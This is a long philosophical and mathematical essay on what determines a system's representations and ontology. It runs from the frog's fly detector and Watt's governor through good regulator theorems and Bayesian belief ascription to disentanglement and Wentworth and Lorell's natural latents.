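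Philosophers ask whether the state in the frog's brain that triggers a snap represents a fly, food, or only a small dark moving thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories that try to answer this by appealing to function. Nobody designed the frog's visual system, so most of these theories explain its function by natural selection. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led selection to preserve them.

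Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that selection can't determine which description is correct. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies are small dark moving things, and vice versa. Snapping at one was then as good for the frog's ancestors as snapping at the other. A biologist may describe the mechanism's function as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things. If the content depends on which description she picks, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

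The standard reply is that selection is a causal process. Hearts make a thumping sound when they pump, but only the pumping kept ancestral animals alive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This rules out properties that merely accompany the useful one, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because the detector fed the frog by responding to small dark moving things. The prey's appearance and its food value both helped to preserve the mechanism, and would have done so even if many of the small dark moving things in the pond had been inedible.

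Ruth Millikan starts from whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. Here the consumer is the prey-catching system, whose job is to feed the frog. When it did that job in the past, and so helped to preserve systems of its kind, there was food where the frog snapped. Light on the retina and dark specks did not feed frogs by themselves. So on Millikan's theory, the signal represents frog food. The signal need not have been reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough to be worth acting on.

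Identifying the consumer doesn't settle what the signal represents, since the system that turns the frog's body could be described as turning it towards food or towards small dark moving things. Millikan's theory settles this mainly by the conditions under which the consumer succeeds, but critics complain that these are too specific. A meal did the frog no good if the fly carried a disease or a crow stood nearby, so the signal might have to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby.

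Karen Neander starts from the mechanism that produces the signal. Selection can favour a mechanism only for something it does. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion. It has never responded to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The mechanism survived because such things were often nutritious, but their nutritional value isn't part of the content. The visual system also responds to the light that reaches the retina, but selection favoured that response as a means of responding to the object, so Neander takes the object as the content.

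A healthy frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it. On Millikan's account, the frog has made a mistake, because its signal represented food and there was none. On Neander's account, its visual system has made no mistake, because the pellet was small, dark and moving. If Fodor's objection holds, function doesn't determine whether the frog made a mistake. The table also covers an edible beetle and the experimenter's hand, which a frog with damage to the thalamus (a region that includes the pretectum) will try to catch.

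| What the signal represents | Edible beetle | Pellet | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | error | error | error |
| Frog food (Millikan) | correct | error | error |
| Small dark moving thing (Neander) | correct | correct | error |

The last column matters for Neander, because a theory on which the frog could never be wrong would not be a theory of representation. Nicholas Agar combines the two contents into "small, dark, moving food", so the frog's response to the pellet is again an error. David Papineau accepts that the content is indeterminate in animals without distinct beliefs and desires, and Dennett sees no problem with that.

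A thought experiment by Pietroski shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to find it, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection preserves the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the state represents, on her theory, that there are fewer snorf this way, whereas on Neander's it represents red. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk eagerly towards it. So on Millikan's theory, the kimu have a state about snorf even if they couldn't recognise one in front of them.

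The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces part of the disagreement to different views of why we ascribe content. Vision scientists explain how an animal gets from visible features to a response, which favours Neander's answer. Others want content to show why behaviour is reasonable, and wanting to avoid a predator is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. Neither view is generally accepted. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the indeterminacy problem as a major reason for suspecting that no naturalistic theory of content can succeed.

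### How much to credit the frog with

In Fodor's simplified pond, "fly" and "small dark moving thing" apply to the same objects, so both describe whatever the frog snaps at. The frog's ontology would still differ depending on which description we used for what it represents. If it represents flies, its ontology contains a kind of animal, which stays a fly when it sits still or dies, whereas if it represents small dark moving things, its ontology contains only a look and a movement.

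The pellet is a small dark moving thing but not a fly, so the two categories partition things differently. The frog treats the pellet like a fly, and if both produce the same signals in the optic nerve, the data processing inequality implies that no later part of the brain can tell them apart by sight. Judged by the distinctions it draws, the frog has the category "small dark moving thing". Anyone who credits it with "fly" or "food" has to say that it has a category whose boundary its own responses don't follow. Millikan can say this, but her evidence concerns the frog's ancestors. If stray particles collided and formed an exact copy of the frog, the copy would snap at the same things and so draw the same partition. But it would have no ancestors, so on both Millikan's theory and Neander's, its signal would represent nothing.

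Even the modest description "small dark moving thing" may suggest too much structure. It seems to involve three variables, but a convexity detector has a single response that requires all three properties together, so its fibre doesn't track darkness separately from size. Fodor later raised the harder case of properties that no experiment could separate, such as having three sides and having three angles. Both pick out the same closed, straight-sided figures, so the categorising view can't distinguish them. On the factoring view they may differ, because one category could be built from a concept of sides and the other from a concept of angles.

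Habituation, like snapping, is evidence of what an animal distinguishes. If an experimenter repeatedly shows a toad the same worm-like dummy, the toad stops responding, but a dummy of the same size with different markings can bring the response back in full. The toad can therefore tell apart two things that it had treated equally as prey, so its ontology is finer than the division into prey and everything else.

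Learning could provide evidence for the category "food". Dretske once proposed that a state represents a distant feature, rather than the cues that indicate it, only if the animal can learn new cues for the same feature. Toads regularly fed by hand change what they respond to, which looks like learning a new cue for food. But Ewert found that this training made them less selective for prey-like shapes, and he suggests that it also strengthens their responses to objects that resemble predators. A toad that had learned that the hand means food should still have rejected the crosswise strip.

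## The steam engine governor

The purpose of a steam engine's governor is undisputed, unlike that of the frog's prey detector. James Watt designed the governor to keep an engine turning at a steady speed. The flywheel drives an upright spindle, from which two metal balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

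Write θ for the angle between an arm and the spindle, l for the length of the arm, g for gravity and ω for the speed of the spindle in radians per second. The acceleration of the arms is

θ″ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − cθ′,

where the first term comes from the spin, the second from gravity and the third from friction. Once the arms have stopped moving, θ″ and θ′ are both zero, and dividing by sin θ leaves

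cos θ = g/(lω²).

If the arms are half a metre long, a spindle turning 50 times a minute holds them at about 44 degrees, and one turning 60 times a minute holds them at about 60 degrees. Below about 42 turns a minute, no angle satisfies the formula, and the arms hang straight down. The governor therefore groups all low speeds together and gives each higher speed its own angle. In steady running, the angle alone fully describes the governor's state. While the arms are moving, a full description also needs their velocity, because they can pass through the same angle on the way up and on the way down.

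The settled angle also depends on the engine's load. In the usual simplified equations, the driving force of the steam is proportional to cos θ and must balance the load when the engine runs steadily. A load 44% heavier slows the spindle from 60 turns a minute to 50, because the arms must drop that far to let in the extra steam. Someone who knew these equations could work out either the speed or the load from the settled angle.

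### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can do something that looks intelligent without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and repeat. That device would need symbols for the speed and the discrepancy. Watt's governor has no such steps because its arms and the engine act on each other continuously. Van Gelder held that the equations of motion fully explain this interaction, and that calling the arms' angle a representation of the speed adds nothing. He also pointed out that the angle matches the speed only when the engine has settled. If the spindle jumps from 50 turns a minute to 60, the arms take time to rise, and until they do, their angle corresponds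 to a lower speed.

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle stands in for the speed. A valve can't respond directly to a flywheel's speed, so the arms are there to provide something that varies with the speed and can also move a lever. The lag seems a weak objection, since a slow thermometer still indicates the temperature. But Bechtel's argument resembles Dretske's about the strip in a thermostat, so Ramsey's firing pin example is a problem for it too.

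*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) traces most of the discomfort with Bechtel's view to the fact that the governor's parts interact by force. That can't settle the matter, because the components of a digital controller also act on one another physically. A better question is why the angle should represent the speed rather than the load, since it fits both equally well. If someone disconnects the spindle from the engine and turns it by hand, the arms rise and fall with the spindle's speed, whatever load the engine is carrying. This shows that the load affects the angle only by changing the speed.

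### What a good regulator must contain

"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" is the title of a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. If that were a theorem, the governor would be a model of the engine whatever van Gelder thought about its parts. In their setting, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, and a good regulator keeps the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. They proved that the simplest good regulators always respond to a given state in the same way. The response is then a function of the state, which is what they meant by a model.

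This result is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The conclusion is also weak. A function can give the same value everywhere, so if one response works in every state, a regulator that always makes that response counts as a model even though it doesn't distinguish between states. People still take the title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that every effective regulator contains a model, and denies only that this makes the regulator conscious.

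Some tasks do force a regulator to draw distinctions. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) considers a challenge with two equally likely values, which can affect the regulator's action only through its sensor. If each value calls for a different response, a regulator with no information about the challenge succeeds half the time. Succeeding 90% of the time requires at least 0.53 bits of information, the amount the light sensor with the loose contact could supply. The requirement disappears if the challenge is predictable or if one response suits both values. So a regulator's success doesn't show how much it distinguishes unless we also know how hard the task was.

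Control theorists have their own result, the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out its assumptions. An environment produces disturbances that affect a machine, and a controller acts on that machine. The controller must bring the whole system to its target from any starting point and keep it there. Once the system is on target, the controller must run without reacting to the machine. Under these assumptions, the controller is a coarse copy of the whole system, meaning that each state of the whole system corresponds to one state of the controller, and the correspondence still holds after both advance one step. To conclude that the controller models the environment alone, one must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues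 find hard to motivate.

For example, suppose an engine's load alternates every minute between light and heavy, and a rotating cam sets the valve to narrow and wide in step with it. Anyone who knows the cam's position can work out the present load and the next one. Watt's governor violates the assumption that the controller runs by itself, because its arms have to keep reacting when the load fluctuates irregularly.

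John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a stronger result called the "gooder regulator" theorem. His regulator first receives training data and can store information about it only in one component, the model. The regulator then receives new data and a "game", a problem to solve by acting on the system. If the regulator plays every game optimally and its model keeps as little information as possible, the model is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, which is the probabilities of the system's possible states given the training data.

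The 2023 post that proposed the formula F(x) = R(O(x)) accepted this proof but made two objections to applying it to neural networks. The first is that the theorem allows only the model component to retain anything from the training data, but training usually adjusts all of a network's learned settings, so the whole network would have to be the model. The theorem would then constrain the output that the network passes to some larger system, and would show nothing about a model of the world inside the network. The second is that a regulator has to keep information when it might face any of an arbitrarily large set of games, but nobody trains networks on such a set. One reply to the post was that researchers who discuss agents and world models often mean future systems, and that people disagree about how far those systems will have such models.

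A different kind of theorem starts from an agent's choices and works back to its model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose that the disease has a mild and a severe form, that the agent expects treatment B to cure half of all patients, and that it expects treatment A to cure 20% of severe cases. If it switches to A as soon as 60% of patients have the mild form, its estimate m of A's cure rate in mild cases must satisfy

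0.6m + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5,

so m is 0.7. The agent never has to report this number. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt used agents' choices in this way to show that agents which adapt well enough to changes in their surroundings must have learned a causal model of them.

In 2025 Richens and other co-authors proved a related theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. They assumed an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the probabilities of moving between states never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent must accept goals as instructions, and for every goal in a large class, including goals with many steps, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. An experimenter can then offer it a choice between two goals, such as making an action produce a certain result at most k times in 100 attempts,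 or more than k times. If the action has that result 70% of the time, a good agent switches goals when k is near 70. Repeating this for every action and state gives estimates of the environment's probabilities, which become more accurate as the goals get longer.

Watt's governor has one goal and can't take instructions, so this theorem does not apply to it. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the probabilities can be reconstructed from an agent's behaviour. It does not show how the agent divides up the world, because the experimenter defines every goal using a list of states fixed in advance.

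### Writing the governor as a Bayesian

The governor can be given beliefs too, if an observer is willing to supply them. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, did this with active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which perception and action both reduce the error in an agent's predictions. Their imaginary agent observes the arm angle θ and explains it by a hidden state x of the engine:

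θ = x + noise,
x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + noise.

In the second line, the hidden state returns to θ₀, the settled angle for the current load, at a rate set by α. The agent keeps an estimate μ of the hidden state. It adjusts μ and acts on the engine to reduce a weighted sum of two squared errors. One is the difference between θ and μ, and the other is how far μ departs from the motion predicted by the second line.

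Two assumptions turn this agent into an engine with a governor. First, α is very large, so the second error outweighs the first and the estimate settles at θ₀ almost at once. The agent can then reduce only the difference between θ and θ₀, which it does by acting. Second, the weight on that difference equals k/I, where I measures the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed and k relates the arms to the driving force. With a convenient choice for the effect of an action on the angle, the rule for action a becomes

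a′ = −sin θ₀ × (k/I) × (θ − θ₀).

This is the ordinary equation for changes in the engine's speed near steady running.

The agreement is exact, but it required choosing α so large that the arm angle has practically no influence on the agent's estimate, which stays at θ₀ until the load changes. The agent is therefore hardly learning from its observations. The noise terms express an observer's uncertainty, and nobody could find α by taking the governor apart. The paper calls looking for the generative model inside the governor "a category mistake". It also notes that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

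*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts that the governor can be described as performing inference, but prefers to say that, for an observer, it *is* a model of its environment rather than that it *has* one. On this view, we are justified in saying that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to testable predictions nobody would have made without it. The Bayesian governor does badly by this standard, since its equation was already in engineering textbooks. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the system's own dynamics, rather than a modeller, determine which variables carry its beliefs.

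### The consistency condition

An observer who ascribes beliefs to a device still has to follow rules. Virgo and colleagues state them for devices that move in discrete steps without any randomness. For each internal state x of the device, the observer names a set B(x) of environmental states and says that the device, when in x, believes the environment is in one of them. Suppose that in state x the device takes action a, receives the sensor reading s and moves to state x′. Write update(B(x), a, s) for the set of environmental states that could come next, given that the environment started in B(x), the action was a and the reading was s. The beliefs are consistent if, for every state and every reading,

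update(B(x), a, s) ⊆ B(x′).

The beliefs ascribed after the step must allow everything that a careful reasoner would still think possible. They may allow more, because the device is allowed to lose information. The Bayesian version uses probabilities instead of sets, and the probabilities ascribed to the new state must equal those that Bayes's theorem gives from the old probabilities and the reading.

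The cam shows what the condition excludes. One observer might say that the cam believes the load is light when it is in the narrow position and heavy when it is in the wide position. These beliefs are consistent, because a light load is always followed by a heavy one and the narrow position is always followed by the wide one. An observer who says that the cam always believes the load is light fails the test, since a careful reasoner would expect a heavy load next. An observer who says that the cam always believes the load is "light or heavy" passes, but the same ascription would pass for any device. Consistency also doesn't require truth, because if the cam starts out of step with the load, the first observer's ascription is still consistent even though every belief in it is false.

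Virgo and colleagues use the condition to prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. The observer first decides which combinations of device and environment states are good. The device is a good regulator if there is a collection of good combinations that the whole system never leaves once it is in it. The observer can then let B(x) contain every environmental state that occurs together with x in that collection. The proof shows that these beliefs are consistent exactly when the system never leaves the collection. A device is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can ascribe consistent beliefs to it according to which its goal is always met.

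A doorstop passes the test, but it has only one state, so the observer must always ascribe the same belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable and will remain so. That belief may be complicated, but it never depends on anything that happens to the doorstop. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue. A small change to the engine makes it more like the detective. Suppose the load is either always light or always heavy, and the valve starts in a middle position and moves to narrow or wide when a gauge shows which. The observer can ascribe the belief "light or heavy" to the middle position, "light" to narrow and "heavy" to wide. The gauge reading therefore makes the ascribed belief more specific, which never happens with the doorstop or the cam.

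Virgo and colleagues argue that the observer's choices can't easily be eliminated. The observer has to decide where the device ends and its environment begins, what its goal is, and which of the possible collections of good combinations to use. Different choices lead the observer to attribute different beliefs to the device. But the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the device, as Dennett said of the patterns that make it useful to treat something as a believer.

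An observer must also decide what the model is a model of. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) treat all histories that lead to the same predictions as one state of the model, and show that these states depend on what one wants to predict. In their example, an agent can either toss a hidden coin again or leave it as it is, and after each action it receives an unreliable report of which side is up. If the agent might leave the coin alone for any length of time, the reports can justify infinitely many different probabilities for heads, so a model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But their agent is a simple controller that never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row. A model of what actually happens between this controller and the coin needs only finitely many states. Someone who found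 a compact model in a system like this might think it described how the coin behaves in general, when it covered only what happens under the system's own routine.

Even the division into agent and environment is easy to make. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in Feedback* that any process producing two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding such a description is therefore no evidence that two agents produced the streams.

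### Putnam's rock

If an observer may choose the labels, perhaps anything can be interpreted as anything. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for moving between them. The cam, for example, goes through the sequence narrow, wide, narrow, wide. A rock lying in the sun is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so an observer could label its state "narrow" in the first minute, "wide" in the second, "narrow" in the third and "wide" in the fourth. With these labels the rock goes through the cam's states in the right order, and other labels would give it any other sequence. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, as some philosophers held, the rock would have every kind of mind.

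The argument poses the same problem for ontologies. Someone could label the rock's successive states "lamp on, door open" and so on, to match whatever the lamp and the door did that evening, and claim that the rock distinguishes all four situations in the hut.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the cam had started in the wide position, it would have moved to narrow. Putnam's labels cover only the states the rock went through, so they don't specify what it would have done from a different start. Closing the door also wouldn't have changed the rock in the right way. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) relies on a similar requirement, that the mapping between physical and computational states must be preserved as the physical system changes. Without this requirement, any system would compute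 anything that someone mapped onto it.

Chalmers found that this reply was not enough by itself. Consider an object that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock guarantees a new state at each moment, and the dial records where the sequence started. With suitable labels, this object implements every automaton that takes no inputs, including how it would have run from other starting states. The states of most interesting computations have parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Chalmers therefore added the requirement that an object have a separate physical part for each part of the state, and that these physical parts affect one another as the rule specifies. An automaton with ten parts that each have two possible states has 1,024 states overall, but a single dial with 1,024 positions would not implement it.

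This is the difference between the dial and the two switches in the hut. On the categorising view, requiring that a device would have responded differently in different situations is enough to exclude the rock. The factoring view also needs Chalmers's requirement about parts. Even then, some freedom in labelling remains. A logic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means true, and "or" if high means false. But under either labelling, the gate has two separate inputs, and each affects the output in the same way.

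In Watt's governor, only the arm angle meets these conditions. It responds to the engine's speed, and the valve depends on it. Pulling the balls outwards by hand closes the valve, and clamping the arms keeps the valve where it is however fast the engine runs. The Bayesian description adds an estimate of a hidden state, a rate and a set of weights. No part of the governor follows the estimate separately from the arms, and the modeller chose the rate and weights so that the equations would match. The governor also has no separate part for the load, although its arms settle lower when the load is heavier.

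## A Bayesian learner with latent variables

Unlike Watt's governor, a Bayesian learner keeps estimates of hidden states. It has a generative model, and as data come in it uses Bayes's theorem to update the probability of each value of each latent variable. The watcher at the hut can do this to estimate whether the keeper is in. Before she looks, the probability that he is in is 0.5. If the lamp is on and the door is open, it rises to 0.405/0.41, or about 0.99. If the lamp is on and the door is closed, the two signs cancel out and it stays at 0.5.

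One reply to *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, the 2023 forum post that proposed the formula F(x) = R(O(x)), identified such a learner's ontology with its latent variables and their relations to the data and to each other. The watcher's ontology is then the keeper and the probabilities that connect his presence with the lamp and the door. If she decides that he comes in more often when it rains and adds rain as another latent variable, her ontology also includes rain and its connection to the keeper. A second watcher might store the probabilities of the four situations as a plain table. She would make the same predictions about the lamp and the door, but she would have no latent variables and so no ontology in this sense.

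A latent variable doesn't have to match anything real. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of people whose models contain variables for spirits. It also argues that an agent's goals usually concern latent variables. A watcher who wants the keeper to be warm has a goal about somebody she has never seen. If the data don't determine which latent variables her model has, they don't determine what her goals are about either.

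### Letting the probabilities choose

Counting left three possible pairs of two-way splits of the hut to cross: lamp with door, lamp with agreement, and door with agreement. A learner that knows how often each situation occurs can also check which of these pairs are independent.

Suppose the lamp and the door are independent, the lamp is on with probability p, and the door is open with probability q. When the lamp is on, the two agree if the door is open, which has probability q. When the lamp is off, they agree if the door is closed, which has probability 1 − q. The lamp and the agreement are independent only if these two numbers are equal, so q must be 0.5. By the same reasoning, the door and the agreement are independent only if p is 0.5.

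| Lamp on | Door open | Lamp with door | Lamp with agreement | Door with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | independent | independent | independent |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | independent | independent | dependent |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | independent | dependent | dependent |

In the last row, lamp and door agree with probability 0.8 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when it is off. A learner that treated the lamp's state as unrelated to whether the two agree would miss about 0.1 bits of shared information every evening. Here the probabilities do determine which two variables to use, and these are the two that most people would have named.

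They choose differently once the keeper is involved. With the keeper's habits as described earlier, lamp and door agree on 82% of evenings, whether the lamp is on or off and whether the door is open or closed. The lamp and the door are therefore each independent of the agreement, but not of each other. A learner that looked only for independent variables would pick "agreement" and one of the other two. A learner that can posit an unseen keeper can use "lamp" and "door", because they are independent given whether he is in. The same four probabilities support either division, depending on whether the learner allows latent variables.

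### Turning the axes

Psychologists met a continuous version of this problem when they tried to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, a method called factor analysis. Suppose that a pupil's exam results depend on verbal ability v and numerical ability n. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

history = 0.8v + 0.2n + noise,
physics = 0.2v + 0.8n + noise.

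Now define two other variables, a = (v + n)/√2 and b = (v − n)/√2. On a chart with v and n as its axes, these are new axes at 45 degrees to the old ones. The cloud of pupils on that chart is round, so it looks the same from any angle, and a and b are also independent bell curves with variance 1. In terms of the new variables,

history = 0.71a + 0.42b + noise,
physics = 0.71a − 0.42b + noise.

One psychologist concludes that pupils differ in verbal and numerical ability, and another that they differ in general ability and in a leaning towards words over numbers. Both accounts predict the same spread of marks in each subject and the same correlation between subjects, so no number of further exams in these two subjects could decide between them. The second pair of factors is a rotation of the first, and any other angle of rotation works equally well, so there are infinitely many pairs. Factor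 analysts usually choose an angle by convention, for example one at which each exam depends mainly on one factor.

The ambiguity here depends on the bell curves, just as it depended on the even chances in the table's first row, and other distributions can remove it. If v and n each range evenly from −1 to 1, the cloud is a square. The tilted variables are no longer independent, because a pupil with the highest possible a must have a b of 0. But this removes the ambiguity only if the exam results are weighted sums of the abilities. If latent variables can affect the data in any way at all, the ambiguity returns.

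Francesco Locatello and co-authors proved this in 2019 for disentanglement, which in machine learning means getting a network to represent, say, the colour, shape and position of an object by separate variables. Many methods tried to do this from unlabelled pictures alone. They showed that for any set of two or more independent continuous latent variables, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution in which each variable depends on all the original ones.

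We can construct such a set for a hut with a dimmer on its lamp and a door that can stand at any angle. Suppose that brightness and angle each range evenly from 0 to 1. We stretch both scales so that each variable follows a bell curve, turn the axes by 45 degrees, and squeeze each new scale so that its values again range evenly from 0 to 1. The two new variables are independent and have the same distribution as before, but each one mixes brightness and angle. A model that uses them can still generate every picture of the hut with the right probability, because it can undo the three steps before drawing. The construction also works for lopsided distributions, since stretching can turn any continuous distribution into a bell curve. The ordinary lamp and door, at 0.9 and 0.8, avoided this problem only because a variable with two values can't be stretched into a bell curve.

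Locatello and co-authors also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and without labels they found no reliable way to tell which models had separated the variables well. Under the theorem, a learner can still find brightness and angle, but something besides the distribution of the pictures must lead it there. Later researchers have therefore looked for what else could do so. Some give the learner several views of the same scene, or pictures from before and after somebody changed one thing. Others restrict how latent variables can produce a picture.

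### Agreement about everything observable

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the general difficulty that different theories can fit all the same observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) restate it for learners: two models can make identical predictions but have radically different internal structures.

Such a pair is easy to construct. Alice, the watcher at the hut, believes in a keeper who is in on half of all evenings, and each sign appears with probability 0.9 when he is in and 0.1 when he is out. Bob, another watcher, believes in a caretaker who is also in on half of all evenings. The caretaker always lights the lamp when he is in and never leaves it on when he is out. The door is open with probability 0.82 when he is in and 0.18 when he is out. Bob therefore gives "on, open" a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, the same as Alice, and their probabilities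 for the other three situations also match.

Alice and Bob will always agree about what they are going to see. But on an evening when the lamp is on and the door is closed, Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is in, while Bob is certain of it. They also can't translate between her keeper and his caretaker. "The caretaker is in" means only that the lamp is on, and a lit lamp gives Alice's keeper a 90% chance of being in, so Bob's beliefs about his caretaker don't settle whether her keeper is in.

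In practice people understand each other fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which they couldn't do unless they had already narrowed down what a word was likely to mean. Different neural networks also appear to develop similar internal representations. So Wentworth and Lorell asked when a learner like Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be.

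### The conditions for a guaranteed translation

They assume that Alice and Bob have the same predictive distribution over some data, and that they agree on a way to divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. They also assume that each learner's latent variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. This is the mediation condition. In symbols, a latent variable Λ mediates between the parts if

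P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's keeper and Bob's caretaker both meet it for the lamp and the door. The other condition is redundancy. A variable Λ′ is redundant if each part on its own is enough to work out its value, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

The hut can have a natural latent if its evenings follow a different pattern. Suppose that all four situations are equally probable on the first evening, and that a visitor tosses a coin during the night. On heads he changes both the lamp and the door, and on tails he leaves both alone. Let X₁ be the situation on the first evening and X₂ the situation on the second. The visitor never alters whether lamp and door agree, so we can tell from either evening alone whether they do, which makes agreement redundant. Agreement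 also mediates between the evenings. If we know that lamp and door agree, the coin makes "on, open" and "off, closed" equally probable on the second evening, whichever of them we saw on the first. "Agreement" is therefore a natural latent here, although it looked like an artificial way to describe the hut. "Lamp" is not one, because we can't tell from the second evening whether the lamp was on during the first.

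The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To see why, suppose that Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has just one possible value. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′.

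This gives Alice her guarantee. If her variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, and since Bob's variable mediates, his determines hers, however strange his ontology is. In the visitor's hut, Bob might explain the second evening by the full situation on the first, or by the agreement together with the phase of the moon, but any such variable determines whether lamp and door agree. The translation may work only from Bob's variable to Alice's, because his can contain information that hers lacks. If both use natural latents, each variable determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels.

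Alice can get the guarantee only if her variable satisfies the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since once we know X₁ exactly, X₂ adds no information about it. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in this case, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. Bob's caretaker, who is in exactly when the lamp is on, is an example of choosing X₁ or X₂ as the latent variable.

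The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way, and its result depends on the division they choose. The visitor's two evenings produce four observations, and they could put the two of the lamp in X₁ and the two of the door in X₂. Either pair is enough to work out whether the visitor changed anything, and given that, the two pairs are independent. With this division the natural latent is the result of the coin toss. "Agreement" is not a natural latent, because it can't be worked out from the lamp alone. So something else has to determine what counts as a part before the theorem can determine which latent variable is safe to use.

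### Gases, coins and a hut without a natural latent

Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if the two parts obey a constraint without exception and are independent once we know the constraint's value. For the visitor's two evenings, the constraint is that they agree. The lamp and the door in the keeper's hut obey no such constraint, because all four situations occur, so the only redundant variable is a constant. A constant carries no information, so it can mediate only between parts that are already independent, and the lamp and the door share 0.32 bits. They therefore have no exact natural latent, and Alice has no guarantee that her keeper will translate into another watcher's terms.

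Most of the interesting cases are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any chunk with very many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is very nearly redundant. The molecules move chaotically, so once the temperature is known, the exact state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the exact state of a distant one. The temperature therefore also nearly mediates between them. If the argument is right, any learner that can explain what distant chunks of a gas have in common has a variable from which one can work out the temperature.

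How good the guarantee is depends on how far a variable falls short of the two conditions. For any Λ and Λ′,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ. The first term on the right is the information that the two parts still share given Λ, which is zero for a perfect mediator. The other two terms are the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when we know only one part or only the other. If all three terms are zero, the left side is also zero, and we recover the exact theorem.

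Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a perfect mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. The medians can differ when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%, and in that range each median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits. Doubling this gives a general limit of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the first median for someone who knows the bias. In this case the limit can be halved, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

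More evidence can also reduce the uncertainty that other mediating variables leave about Alice's keeper. The lamp alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether he is in. Suppose instead that he leaves ten signs, each right nine times in ten, and that Alice puts five in each of two parts. Five signs leave only about 0.04 bits, so any other variable that mediates between the two parts leaves at most about 0.09 bits. Grouping the evidence into fewer parts also helps, because Wentworth and Lorell's error limits get worse as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, they advise comparing the first 500 with the last 500 instead of treating each roll as a part.

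### When the predictions only nearly agree

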